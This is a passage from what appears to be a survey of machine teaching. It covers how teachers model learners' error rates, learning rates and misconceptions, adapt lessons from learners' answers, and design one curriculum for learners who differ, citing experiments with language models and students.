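The effect of these errors depends on how the learner uses each check. Telle and colleagues' naive learner discards a concept as soon as an example seems not to fit it. Their prudent learner keeps every concept, counts how many examples seem to fit each one, and picks the concept with the highest count. The table shows each learner's chance of ending with the target as its only choice when there is one rival concept, every example separates the two, and each check has a 10% chance of error.

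| Examples | Naive learner | Prudent learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 81% |
| 3 | 73% | 98% |
| 10 | 35% | over 99.9% |

Each extra example gives the naive learner another chance to discard the right answer, but an occasional mistake hardly affects the prudent learner once there are enough correct checks.

Telle and colleagues state a theorem that extra examples can never hurt the prudent learner if the chance of error is below one half and depends only on the item. The theorem is false as stated, as a small change to their own example shows. An item with a 10% chance of error gives this learner an 81% chance of success, and adding an item with a 20% chance of error raises that to 89%. But if the second item has a 45% chance of error, adding it lowers the chance of success to 70%. The learner gives its checks of the two items equal weight, so a check that is little better than a coin toss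 can cancel a reliable one. In this example, the second item helps only if its chance of error is below about 32%.

A learner's errors also affect which rule the teacher should teach. Telle and colleagues distinguish a learner who only has to name the concept from one who has to use it. Suppose a learner makes mistakes 20% of the time when applying the exact rule, but always correctly applies a simpler rule that agrees with the exact one on 90% of items. If the learner has to use the concept, the simpler rule is better to teach because it gives the right answer more often.

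To see whether such errors matter in practice, Telle and colleagues taught GPT-5-nano, a small language model, with its reasoning set to the minimum. The concepts were the multiples of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 among the numbers up to 1,000. For every number and each of the five divisors, they asked the model 20 times whether the divisor divided the number, a check on which stronger models make almost no mistakes. They then gave it a number divisible by only one of the five and asked 100 times which one.

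Numbers that the model had reliably checked made good lessons, and its error rate on them was always below 10% and often zero. A teacher who ignored the checking errors could have picked numbers on which the model failed more than half the time, or even every time. One simple method picked 10, 14, 11, 13 and 34 to teach the five concepts, and the model's error rate on each was at most 2%. Some numbers with many checking errors also worked well, perhaps because the model recognized the right divisor without considering the others.

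Lessons that needed two numbers went much worse. To teach "multiples of 5", for instance, the lesson gave 35 as a multiple and 119 as a number that isn't one. The first example leaves 5 and 7 as candidates, and the second rules out 7. Error rates for the five concepts taught this way were 77%, 64%, 39%, 78% and 100%. A learner who ignored the negative example and guessed between the two remaining candidates would have been wrong only half the time.

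This result doesn't contradict the benefit of extra examples for the prudent learner, because the lesson needs both numbers in each pair, and a mistake about either can ruin the lesson. The experiment also tests arithmetic as much as learning, since the model only had to answer a direct question about divisors.

### When extra examples help

Every example in the smallest teaching set is necessary, so if the learner misreads or forgets one, the rest can't make up for it. Adding examples beyond this minimum is an obvious precaution, but whether it works depends on what is wrong with the model.

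Repetition helps when the lesson pushes the learner in the right direction but by the wrong amount. If the ridge teacher can't show anything larger than x = 1, a hundred copies of the example x = 1 with a label of 2.02 have the same effect as one example at x = 10, and the result again stays between 1.96 and 2.02. For the learner with two hypotheses whose teacher assumed an η of 0.9, seven more examples would reduce the error from 11% to 0.1%. With the extra examples, both lessons lose some of the brevity that made them optimal.

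When the teacher has overlooked a hypothesis, it helps to vary the examples but not to repeat them. Suppose the target is "only berry 1 is poisonous", and the teacher doesn't know that the learner thinks two of the three berries may be poisonous. Showing berry 1 a hundred times won't change that belief. Showing that berries 2 and 3 are harmless will, even though those examples are redundant under the teacher's model. A teacher who suspects the model is incomplete therefore has a reason to include examples that seem redundant.

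Extra examples can also be useless or harmful. They don't help a learner who can't perceive the relevant feature, and they make things worse for a naive learner who discards concepts by mistake. They also make things worse for a gradient learner that is more than twice as fast as the teacher thinks, unless the teacher switches to smaller items. Before adding examples, the teacher needs to know at least roughly how the learner uses them.

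### Scoring a lesson under several learner models

A designer can look for some of these failures before using a lesson with real students. The usual method is to try the lesson on a simulated student, but a simulation based on the model used to design the lesson will repeat that model's errors. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, proposed testing each teaching policy under several learner models. Each row of the matrix is a model, each column is a policy, and each entry is the predicted result. A policy that does well in every row is a safer choice than one that does well only under the model used to design it.

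The earlier results for the ridge learner can serve as a small matrix of this kind, with the three values of λ as the models. They favor x = 10 with a label of 20.2. A gradient learner added to the matrix, with a starting weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.25, would reach a weight of 50.5 after that lesson, but a weight of 1 after x = 1 with a label of 4. A designer who varies only the parameters of one model can easily miss this failure.

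Doroudi describes in *Where's The Reward?* how the method came out of a disappointing experiment with a fractions tutor. The researchers fitted a statistical model called G-SCOPE to data from earlier students and used it to design an adaptive policy for choosing problems. They compared this policy with a baseline that cycled through topics in a fixed order. The table shows the average scores on the final test, out of 16. The two other models are Bayesian knowledge tracing, which treats each skill as either learned or not learned, and deep knowledge tracing, which uses a neural network to predict a student's answers.

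| Source of the score | Baseline | Adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|
| G-SCOPE model | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| Real students | 5.5 | 4.9 |

The model used to design the adaptive policy predicted that it would beat the baseline by 3.2 points. Real students did slightly worse with it than with the baseline, though the difference was not significant. Of the other two models, one predicted a much smaller gain and the other a loss, so testing the policy on them would have given some warning. But the model that predicted the loss also overestimated the baseline score by more than four points, so it did not describe these students accurately.

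In a stronger test, the researchers then used the matrix to choose a new policy in advance. This policy gave students the quickest problems first and skipped any whose skills they seemed to have mastered. The models predicted gains of 0.31 to 2.23 points over the baseline. In the classroom, students averaged 7.97 with the new policy and 8.12 with the baseline.

Doroudi attributes the failure to differences between the new students and the earlier ones, and to the models not properly accounting for how long each problem would take. All the models used times from the earlier data, in which students had often reached the quick problems after a lot of practice. When the new policy put those problems at the beginning, they took much longer. Adding more models to the matrix would not have revealed this mistake if they too had used the same times.

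## Adapting to a learner who is not known in advance

A teacher with a wrong learner model can often discover the mistake from the learner's answers. The gradient learner jumped back and forth across its target because the teacher kept showing the same item and never checked the result. The teacher could have learned how to fix the lesson from one answer.

### Solving for the learning rate

Suppose again that the learner predicts wx for an item x, its weight w starts at 1 and the target is 3. The teacher knows all of this but not the learning rate r. After one item x with its true label of 3x, the weight is

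w = 1 + 2rx²

because the learner starts 2 away from the target. The teacher then asks for a prediction at x = 1, which is simply w, and rearranges:

r = (w − 1) / (2x²)

If the first item was x = 1 and the learner answers 2, the learning rate r is 0.5. An item with x² = 1/r takes this kind of learner to the target in one step, so the teacher's last example is x = 1.41 with its true label, 4.24. Two examples and one question are enough for any learning rate. A teacher who doesn't know the starting weight needs to ask one more question at the beginning.

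This works only if the learner's answer is exact. In the table, the weight is 2 after the first example, but the learner's answer may be inexact.

| Learner's answer | Estimated rate | Second item | Weight after second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.15 | 2.67 |
| 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.29 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 3 |
| 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.58 | 3.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 |

An answer that is 0.5 too high leaves the learner 0.33 short of the target, while one that is 0.5 too low makes it overshoot by 1, so it ends up as far away as it was before the second example. In general, if the first example moves the weight by m and the answer is off by e, the second example leaves a fraction e/(m + e) of the error. Noise therefore matters most with slow learners. At a learning rate of 0.05, the first example moves the weight by only 0.1, so an answer that is 0.2 too low would imply that the learner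 is moving away from the target.

A cautious teacher can plan for the fastest learner consistent with the answer. If answers are accurate to within 0.2 and the learner says 1.8, the rate is between 0.3 and 0.5. Planning for 0.5 can't cause an overshoot and removes at least 60% of the error, after which the teacher can ask again. Averaging repeated answers would reduce the noise, but a person may change an answer just because the teacher repeated the question. According to *Becoming the Expert* (2015), students' answers are noisiest early in learning, when the teacher most needs to measure the student.

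A teacher can find the penalty weight λ of a ridge regression learner in the same way. If x = 1 with a label of 4 brings the learner to a weight of 1, then λ is 3, and adding x = 1 with a label of 6 brings it to the target of 2. *Know Thy Student* (Wang, Wu and Goodman, 2022) tested a teacher that gave such a learner five trial lessons, each followed by a question. The final lesson then left almost no error, while a teacher who guessed λ could do arbitrarily badly. But the learner started from scratch in every trial, which a person can't do. Measuring λ made no difference for support vector machines that only had to separate two classes, because they learned to do so whatever the teacher assumed. A teacher therefore gains from measuring a quantity only if the result of the lesson depends on it.

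### Learners with many weights

*Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studies a teacher that can't see the learner's weights and may use different features to describe items. The teacher gives the learner an exam and uses the answers to build a virtual learner, a set of weights on the teacher's own features that would produce the same answers. It then chooses examples to suit this virtual learner.

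If a learner with d weights answers with a number or a confidence score, each answer gives one equation, so d questions are enough to find the weights. If it answers only yes or no, the teacher needs roughly d² questions, multiplied by a factor that grows with the required precision. To find an unknown learning rate, the teacher tests the learner, shows it one random example and tests it again. For a learner with 24 weights that gives numerical answers, this takes 24 questions, one example and 24 more questions, or 49 items in total.

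Yes-or-no answers also cannot reveal how confident a learner is, no matter how many questions the teacher asks. A logistic regression learner with a weight of 1 and another with a weight of 10 both say yes to every positive item and no to every negative one. But the item x = 1 with a positive label moves the first learner almost 6,000 times as far as the second, which is already nearly certain of that label. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the teacher already knows the overall size of the weights.

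If the two sets of features differ only by a rotation or reflection, the teacher needs just one exam at the start to calculate every later step, unless the learner forgets. Liu and colleagues modeled forgetting as a random shift after each example. They found that a teacher who knows only the starting weights loses the exponential speed of teaching, but can regain it by continuing to ask questions.

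In a test with handwritten sevens and nines, the learner gave only yes-or-no answers, and the teacher's examples worked about as well as those of a teacher who could see the learner's weights. But the comparison left out the exam rounds, so it measures the quality of the examples and not the total time.

### Estimating the learner during the lesson

In the lake where fish average 30 cm, the learner initially believed they averaged 20 cm and gave this belief as much weight as two fish. A teacher who knows this needs to show only one 50 cm fish, since (2 × 20 + 50)/3 = 30. Suppose the learner's initial estimate is actually 26 cm. The 50 cm fish then raises the estimate to 34 cm, and the teacher, who thinks the learner has reached the target, continues with 30 cm fish. After n fish in total, the error is 12/(n + 2) cm, so it falls to 1 cm after ten fish and to 0.1 cm after 118.

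Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018), in *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*, showed that the error shrinks in this slow way whether the teacher is wrong about the learner's starting belief, its confidence in that belief or both. Their remedy is to ask for the learner's estimate before each example. If that estimate counts for as much as k fish, the teacher should show a fish of length

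30 + k × (30 − estimate)

A learner who answers 26 cm at the start therefore needs a fish of 38 cm.

They tried this with 62 engineering students, who had to learn the average rent of a one-bedroom apartment in an unnamed American city. In every round, each student guessed the average and then saw one rent. One group saw rents that an adaptive program chose to offset their latest guess, another saw random rents, and the third saw rents from a program that used only their first three guesses. The adaptive group had smaller errors than the other two after both 8 and 30 rounds, while the program that used only three guesses did little better than random rents. Since all the students guessed in every round, the advantage came from how the adaptive program used the guesses, not from asking for them. But the program invented the rents it needed and presented them as real, which a tutor for real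 students shouldn't do.

The method also passes the noise in the answers on to the learner. If an answer is off by 1 cm, the next fish is off by k cm, and the learner's new estimate is off by k/(k + 1) cm. With typical noise of 1 cm, the learner's typical error is about 0.7 cm after the first fish and rises toward 1 cm as k grows. After a dozen fish, the fixed lesson is therefore more accurate. Melo and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis by assuming that the noise fades to zero.

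A teacher can do better by combining each answer with its own prediction of the learner's state. A Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects, weights the two by their reliability. If the teacher predicts 31 cm with a typical error of 1 cm, and the learner answers 34 cm with a typical error of 2 cm, the combined estimate is 31.6 cm. Martin-Urcelay, Rozell and Bloch used such a filter to teach a gradient learner in *Online Machine Teaching under Learner Uncertainty* (2024). The teacher knew the learner's learning rate but not its starting weights. In their simulations, a teacher that estimated the weights while teaching did better than one that asked questions first, because the learner made no progress during the questioning and never caught up.

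The teacher designed by Martin-Urcelay and colleagues did well even without any answers from the learner. If a learner has one weight and a learning rate of 0.25, the item x = 2 with its true label moves the weight to the target from any starting point. A teacher that can construct items and give numerical labels can teach d weights with d examples, each acting on a different weight. An exam to find the learner's weights would need at least as many items. An unknown starting point can therefore do less harm than an unknown learning rate. Martin-Urcelay and colleagues also give a general proof that the error shrinks exponentially without feedback, but it has a gap, because it assumes that the teacher's choice is at least as good as an example aimed along the learner's actual error, which this teacher can't see.

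### When the teacher doesn't know the learner's hypotheses

All these teachers know the form of the learner's rule and are missing only some numbers. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) assumes the teacher knows much less. The learner remembers every example and always has a hypothesis that fits them all, but the teacher knows only that the target is among the hypotheses the learner considers.

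A teacher who gets no answers from the learner may have to show every example. Suppose none of 100 berries is poisonous, but the learner suspects one of them and believes the rest are safe. If the teacher knew which berry the learner suspected, one example would be enough. Otherwise the teacher must show all 100, because any berry left out could be the suspected one.

Knowing where the boundary lies doesn't solve the problem, because the learner may use different features. Take three positive items:

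| Item | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Each of the positive items A, B and C has a negative twin with the same numbers and minus signs. The learner uses a cutoff on just one feature, and the correct cutoff is 0. If it uses feature 2, the right lesson is B and its twin, because without B the learner could put its cutoff at 1.5 and get B wrong. A and C are equally important for the other features, so a teacher who doesn't know which feature the learner uses has to show all six items. With k features, the teacher must show all 2k items.

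A teacher who can test the learner between examples does much better. Let m be the number of items, N an upper limit on the number of hypotheses, and δ the acceptable chance of failure. The teacher proceeds as follows:

1. Give each item a weight of 1/m and a random threshold, drawn from an exponential distribution with an average of 1/ln(N/δ).
2. Test the learner's current hypothesis on every item and list its mistakes. If there are none, stop.
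3. If the mistaken items have a total weight below 1, double each of their weights, and repeat until the total is at least 1. Whenever an item's weight passes its threshold for the first time, show that item with its label.
4. Let the learner choose a new hypothesis that fits all the examples, and return to step 2.

Items that the learner repeatedly gets wrong gain weight, so the teacher is likely to show them. This matters because an arbitrarily chosen correction may teach very little. Suppose the learner's cutoff is too high, so that it gets every item between the true cutoff and its own wrong. Showing it the highest of these items may move its cutoff by only one item. The lowest is the only item that every too-high cutoff gets wrong, so showing it rules out all of those cutoffs, and its weight grows fastest.

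If t is the size of the smallest teaching set for a known hypothesis class, the expected number of examples is at most

(1 + t log₂(2m)) × ln(N/δ)

For a cutoff among 1,000 items, with t = 2 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 211 examples. For a million items, it is about 691. Both limits are far above the two examples that an informed teacher needs, but the limit grows much more slowly than the number of items.

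The number of test questions is a bigger obstacle. The teacher tests the learner on every item in every round, which could mean about 22,000 questions for the 1,000 items. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that this suits machines better than people. They also prove that some of this work is unavoidable. In the berry example, the teacher must either ask about each berry or show it, because otherwise the teacher can't be sure the learner has stopped suspecting that berry.

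The method is practical when the learner is a program. Dasgupta and colleagues used it to shrink training sets, stopping when accuracy was within 0.01 of that achieved with the full set. For one artificial set of 4,000 points, 19 were enough. For a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, the method kept 4,445.

A real student's hypotheses may not include the right concept. In *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour*, Cicalese, Filho and colleagues (2020) extended the model to this case, where the teacher can only aim for the best approximation available to the learner. They also proved better limits for learners who are easier to teach than the worst case, such as those who choose at random among the hypotheses that fit the examples, or who prefer hypotheses close to their current one.

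Teachers who use demonstrations face the same problem. A robot may have limits or preferences that keep it from taking certain routes, and *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019) points out that a teacher who doesn't know these constraints and gets no feedback can generally do no better than ignore them. A teacher needs to know less about the learner if it plans around the learner's progress instead of its updating rule, as in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (2021).

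### When adapting helps with a known learner

Even a teacher with a correct model of the learner may gain from watching it, but only with some kinds of learner. Suppose a learner believes that mushrooms grow along all of a 15-meter stretch of path, when in fact there are none. It always believes either that mushrooms grow along one unbroken stretch or that there are none, and each example shows it that one meter is bare. The table gives the number of examples needed in the worst case.

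| What the learner does when an example contradicts it | Teacher sees no guesses | Teacher sees each guess |
|---|---|---|
| switches to any stretch that fits the examples | 15 | 15 |
| keeps the part on one side of the example, with no preference for either side | 15 | 4 |
| keeps the longer part, or the right-hand part if they are equal | 4 | 4 |

The first learner can jump to any meter that the teacher hasn't shown, so knowing its current guess doesn't help the teacher. The second learner never returns to a part it has given up. A teacher who sees which part the learner kept can show the middle of that part each time, which reduces the stretch from 15 meters to 7, 3, 1 and then none. A teacher who can't see which part was kept must show every meter, because any skipped meter might be in that part. The teacher can predict the third learner's behavior without observing it.

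In *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) proved more generally that adapting can reduce the worst-case number of examples only if the learner's preferences depend on its current hypothesis and ties make its next move uncertain. Balbach and Zeugmann's random learner, which keeps its guess until an example contradicts it, meets both conditions, and its teacher needed fewer examples on average when it could see the learner's guesses.

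To test whether people have such preferences, Chen and colleagues asked 215 participants to draw one or two rectangles around the green cells of a grid and then adjust their drawing when the cells changed. Participants mostly made small changes and kept the same number of rectangles when they could. The software may have encouraged this by letting them drag the edges of existing rectangles.

In an experiment with 200 other people, a teacher that adapted to each person's current rectangles needed fewer examples than random teaching or a set-cover lesson. The advantage over set cover was large when people had to go from two rectangles to one, and small when the target had two. But the experiment did not test the fixed lesson designed for learners who make small changes, so the benefit may come partly from a better learner model rather than from adapting.

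### Answers that fit more than one learner

The two logistic learners who give identical yes-or-no answers illustrate a wider problem. A teacher may fit a model perfectly to a learner's answers and still have the wrong model. Bayesian knowledge tracing is a well-known case. Devidze and colleagues note that initial knowledge and learning rate are key parameters in such models. Let k be the chance that a student knows the skill at the start, T the chance of learning it after each question, g the chance of guessing right without it, and s the chance of slipping despite knowing it. After n questions, the chance that the next answer is right is

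(1 − s) − (1 − s − g)(1 − k)(1 − T)ⁿ

Changing g and k together can leave this curve exactly the same. In the table, s is 0 and T is 0.2.

| | Model A: all students guess | Model B: half know the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Know the skill at the start | 0% | 50% |
| Guess right without knowing it | 50% | 0% |
| Right on questions 1, 2 and 3 | 50%, 60%, 68% | 50%, 60%, 68% |
| Right on question 2 after getting question 1 right | 60% | 100% |
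| Right on question 2 after getting question 1 wrong | 60% | 20% |

Researchers have debated whether data can identify these parameters, and the answer depends partly on which data they use. They can tell the two models apart from the order of individual students' right and wrong answers, but not from class averages. A tutor, however, often has to act after a few answers from one student. After one right answer, model B implies that the student knows the skill and can move on, while model A implies an 80% chance that the student still doesn't know it. More questions of the same type distinguish the models only gradually, unless a right answer is followed by a wrong one, which model B rules out. Asking a question that the student can't answer by guessing may be quicker.

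A teacher can also become too sure of a slightly wrong model. Martin-Urcelay and colleagues had a teacher that worked with Spanish words train an Italian-language program to tell positive words from negative ones. Fifty chosen words worked as well as 1,000 random ones, but accuracy dipped along the way. The researchers suspect the teacher had grown certain of an inaccurate estimate, because its model treated the Italian features as an exact rotation of the Spanish ones. Adding artificial uncertainty to each update reduced the dip. The same precaution makes sense for students, because old measurements may become outdated as students forget, get tired or learn from the test itself.

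A teacher with very little evidence about a learner may do better not to personalize at all. In *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023), a teacher chose demonstrations for simulated learners after watching them briefly. When the teacher wrongly assumed the learners were highly rational, it misread their behavior, and its tailored choices worked less well than showing every learner the demonstration that was best on average.

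### Finding a student's misconception

In school subjects, the teacher often needs to know which wrong rule a student is using. A student who writes 1/5 × 2/5 = 2/5 has probably carried over the rule for adding fractions with the same denominator, and needs multiplication examples. A student who writes 1/2 + 1/4 = 2/6 has probably carried over the rule for multiplication, and needs addition examples.

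In *Toward In-Context Teaching*, Ross and Andreas built ATOM, a teacher for students whose prior beliefs are not known in advance. It has a list of student types, each with its own prior beliefs. In every round, it picks the type that makes the student's answers so far most probable, then chooses the example that would most increase such a student's belief in the target. The student attempts each example before seeing the answer, so every example is also a test question and diagnosis takes no extra time. ATOM doesn't choose examples to tell the types apart, though doing so might sometimes be worth a slower start.

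In simulations with fractions, English past tenses and numerical functions, ATOM taught almost as well as a teacher who knew the student's type. The test favored ATOM because the simulated students reasoned as it assumed and belonged to types on its list. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, taught better than random examples did but worse than ATOM. With functions, GPT-4 guessed the student's original type correctly 64% of the time after 10 examples but only 53% after 40. By then many students were answering correctly, so their most recent answers no longer showed their original misconception.

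The results were different in the experiment with people, who had ten minutes to work out what a mystery function did after a false hint had given them a misconception. On a measure of how early and how fully they succeeded, people taught by ATOM or GPT-4 scored between 0.27 and 0.28, compared with about 0.21 for those given random examples. All of the reliable gain came from people with a wrong idea about when the function was undefined. ATOM identified the type of misconception 71% of the time and GPT-4 only 53%, barely above chance for two types, yet people learned about equally well from both. GPT-4 tended to start with small numbers and move to larger ones, which may have made its examples easier to follow. The experiment also had no teacher that used ATOM's method with a fixed guess about the student, so it can't show how much the diagnosis helped.

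Ross and Andreas wrote the list of types by hand. If a student's misconception isn't on the list, the teacher will still choose the closest type and may then spend the lesson correcting a mistake the student never made. Ross and Andreas suggest learning the types from real students' work. Later research has tried other ways to correct the teacher's model of the learner, including the 2025 model of co-adaptation and the learner's corrections in Mirenzi and Admoni's 2026 experiment.

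## One curriculum for learners who differ

A lecture, a textbook or a recorded course gives everyone the same examples, so the teacher can't tailor the lesson to each learner and has to decide whose results count most. The teacher can judge the lesson by the learner who ends up farthest from the target, by the average error, or by how many learners get close enough to meet a standard. The best lesson can depend on which measure the teacher uses, even in a class of two.

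### Two learners at different speeds

Two gradient learners, each with a single weight, start equally far from the target. One has a learning rate of 0.5 and the other 1.5. An example x with its true label multiplies a learner's error by 1 − rx², where r is its learning rate, so the teacher only has to choose x². The table shows how much of the original error remains after one example.

| Teacher's goal | Best x² | Slow learner | Fast learner |
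|---|---|---|---|
| smallest error for the worst-off learner | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| smallest average squared error | 0.8 | 60% | 20% |
| as many learners as possible at the target | 0.67 | 67% | 0% |
| as many learners as possible at the target | 2 | 0% | 200% |

The last two rows are equally good to a teacher who only counts the learners at the target, even though the fast learner's error doubles in one of them.

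The best example for the worst-off learner makes the fast learner overshoot by exactly as much as the slow one falls short. With rates r₁ and r₂, this means that 1 − r₁x² = r₂x² − 1, so

x² = 2 / (r₁ + r₂)

remaining error = (r₂ − r₁) / (r₁ + r₂)

With rates of 0.5 and 1.5, each example halves both errors, and seven examples bring them below 1%. Taught separately, each learner would need only one example. With rates of 0.1 and 1.9, the best x² is still 1, but each example removes only a tenth of the error, so the common lesson takes 44 examples.

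For the average squared error, the best x² depends on each learner's current error e:

x² = (sum of re²) / (sum of r²e²)

This gives x² = 0.8 for the first example and 1.33 for the second, after which both learners have 20% of their error left. Repeating x² = 1 would have left 25%. The teacher who aims at the average does better here even for the worst-off learner, because the other teacher minimizes the largest remaining error at each step without looking ahead.

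A teacher who plans the whole lesson needs only two examples. The first, with x² = 0.67, takes the fast learner to the target, where true labels no longer move it. The second, with x² = 2, then takes the slow learner to the target. This works only if the teacher knows the learning rates accurately. If the teacher uses the same method for rates of 0.1 and 1.9, but the fast learner's rate is really 1.95, the first example leaves the fast learner with 3% of its initial error, and the second, with x² = 10, raises that to 49%.

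### When one lesson can teach everyone

Learners who only eliminate hypotheses can always share a lesson if each has a finite teaching set. The teacher can show all of these sets to everyone, because extra true examples never rule out the target. Ridge regression learners with different penalty weights can't share an exact lesson, for the same reason that a teacher who is unsure of the penalty can't design one.

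Zhu, Liu and Lopes (2017), in *No Learner Left Behind*, therefore allow a small error and look for the shortest lesson that keeps every learner's error within that limit. They call its length the class teaching dimension. This is a minimax measure because the shortest lesson must work even for the worst-off learner.

Return to the lake where fish average 30 cm, and suppose the learners' initial estimates range from 16 to 26 cm. Each learner gives its estimate as much weight as k fish. If at least one learner starts outside the tolerance, the number of fish needed is

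k × (range / (2 × tolerance) − 1)

rounded up, with a minimum of one. If k is 2 and the tolerance is 1 cm, the answer is eight fish, which should average 32.25 cm. The learner who started at 16 cm ends at 29 cm, and the one who started at 26 cm ends at 31 cm.

The formula depends only on the two extreme starting points, not on the number of learners. The best lesson is the one that would teach a learner halfway between those extremes, at 21 cm. This gives some support to teaching for the middle of a class, if the middle means the midpoint of the range. The lesson would be the same if 99 learners started at 26 cm and one started at 16 cm.

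Zhu, Liu and Lopes also describe a teacher who gives up on a small fraction of the learners. They call this ethically questionable but note that it happens in practice. If one learner in 100 starts at 16 cm and the others start between 23 and 26 cm, ignoring that one learner reduces the lesson from eight fish to one fish of 41 cm. A teacher who counts how many learners meet the standard would then report 99% success, although the ignored learner ends up almost 6 cm short of the target.

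### When dividing the class pays

The teacher could instead divide the learners into sections and give each section its own lesson. In the lake example, one fish is enough for any section whose initial estimates span at most 3 cm. Four such sections need four fish, half as many as the undivided class needs, and each learner sees only one. Dividing further would waste the teacher's effort, since individual lessons for 100 learners would take 100 fish.

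Zhu, Liu and Lopes found a similar pattern in a simulation with 1,000 ridge regression learners whose penalty weights ranged from 0.1 to 10. The target weight was 1, the tolerance was 0.1, and no item could be larger than 1.

| How the teacher divides the learners | Examples over all sections |
|---|---|
| one class | 45 |
| best division, into 12 unequal sections | 12 |
| best division into equal sections of similar learners | 21 |
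| one learner per section | 1,000 |

Splitting the class into random sections was a bad idea because each section contained nearly the full range of learners and needed about as many examples as the whole class.

These savings depend on the teacher's freedom to invent examples. In the best division, the section with the largest penalties receives x = 1 with a label of about 10.5, although the true label is 1. If the teacher has to use true labels, the learner with a penalty weight of 10 needs 90 examples even when taught alone, and the same 90 are enough for everyone. Dividing the class can't reduce the teacher's total in that case, though it still saves the other learners time. Sections for stubborn learners in the lake example, with k at 20, also require an unrealistic item. They reduce the total from 80 fish to five, but one of the five would have to be almost three meters long.

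### Choosing each example for the whole class

Yeo, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Classroom Teaching*, developed a method for gradient learners with many weights. Their teacher knows every learner's weights and learning rate, and aims to reduce the average squared error. In each round, it does the following:

1. Work out how far, and in which direction, each learner is from the target.
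2. Choose the length of the example so that no learner moves away from the target.
3. Point the example in the direction that removes the most squared error across the class.
4. Give the example its true label.

An example changes a learner's weights only along its own direction, so a class whose errors point in many directions needs many examples. But there can't be more independent directions than weights or learners. For N learners with d weights each, the number of examples needed to bring the average squared error down to ε grows in proportion to

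min(d, N) × log(1/ε)

The total length of individual lessons for N learners would be proportional to N × log(1/ε). For 300 learners with 25 weights, a shared curriculum reduces the factor in front of the logarithm from 300 to 25. The constant of proportionality grows as the gap between the fastest and slowest learners widens.

The teacher can choose the length to suit the fastest learner, so that nobody overshoots. In the two-learner example, this means repeating x² = 0.67, and the slow learner needs 12 examples to get below 1%. The formula for the average squared error usually gives faster progress, but it is guaranteed to be safe only if the fastest rate is at most twice the slowest. Yeo and colleagues therefore suggest grouping learners into bands, such as rates of 0.05 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4. They also prove that the error still shrinks exponentially if the teacher's estimates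 of the weights are slightly wrong, or if each learner's rate varies randomly around a known average.

The teacher chooses the number of groups that minimizes T + cS, where T is the total number of examples the teacher gives, S is the average number each learner needs, and c is the weight given to the learners' time. In simulations with 300 learners, a single class was best when the learners were similar and c was low, and individual teaching was best when c was high. Between these extremes, grouping learners by learning rate was best. Grouping them by prior knowledge gave the same pattern.

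Another simulation shows why prior knowledge matters. Yeo and colleagues simulated 60 learners based on mistakes real people had made in telling butterflies from moths. Some took tiger moths for butterflies, while others took peacock butterflies for moths. The lesson for the whole class began with a tiger moth, which did little for the learners who misidentified peacock butterflies. Separate lessons for each type of mistake needed only a few more examples in total, and each learner saw considerably fewer. The method also chose handwriting samples for children with shaky, slanted or distorted letters, but the study didn't test whether the samples improved any child's writing.

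### Learners who need different routes

In all these models, every example affects every learner. In *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding*, Taşkesen (2026) studies learners who get nothing from an explanation until they know its prerequisites. Suppose one learner needs addition to understand objects arranged in rows and columns, while another needs rows and columns to understand addition. Both need the two ideas before they can learn multiplication. Taught separately, each could learn multiplication in three lessons, but a shared course takes four: addition, rows and columns, addition again, then multiplication.

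The cost can be much higher. Taşkesen proves that k types of learner who each need L lessons may need a common course of

k(L − 1) + 1

lessons. For three types who need five lessons each, that is 13. This is the cost when the types share no steps except the last, which is unlikely in most school subjects.

In the same model, suppose ten learners each need five lessons and the tutor has time for 40. If everyone gets four lessons, nobody finishes, but if eight learners get five each, those eight finish and the other two get nothing. A tutor who wants as many learners as possible to finish would choose the second plan. But this assumes that four lessons out of five are worthless, and a tutor who values partial knowledge or cares about the worst-off learner could reasonably disagree.

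### One learner model for every student

An adaptive tutor that uses the same learner model for every student can treat them too much alike, even if it gives each one a different amount of practice. Tutors based on Bayesian knowledge tracing usually end practice on a skill when the estimated chance that the student knows it reaches 95%. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated slow learners, who had a 5% chance of learning the skill from each question, and fast learners, who had a 30% chance. Fitting one model to a mixture of the two gave a chance of 9.6%. In the table, extra questions are those that students answered after learning the skill.

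| Rule for ending practice | Slow learners who never learned the skill | Fast learners who never learned it | Extra questions, slow | Extra questions, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| common model | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| correct model for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

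The common model stopped too early for some slow learners and wasted fast learners' time. It was still much fairer than giving everyone the same number of questions, which would have taken about 46 extra questions per student to make the gap as small.

Fitting a separate model to each group helps only if the model has the right form. Doroudi and Brunskill simulated students who improved gradually. With one model for both groups, slow learners had a 49% chance of answering the next question correctly when they were judged to have reached mastery, and fast learners had a 60% chance. With separate models, the chances were 45% and 56%, so the gap remained and both groups did worse.

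Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, set a stricter standard, under which a fair tutor teaches every student all the skills in the shortest time possible for that student. No tutor can fully meet this standard without knowing each student in advance, but a tutor can get closer by estimating the student's learning rate while teaching. Tschiatschek and colleagues compared three models on 20 skills with the same two kinds of simulated learner.

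| Model | Skills learned, slow | Questions, slow | Skills learned, fast | Questions, fast |
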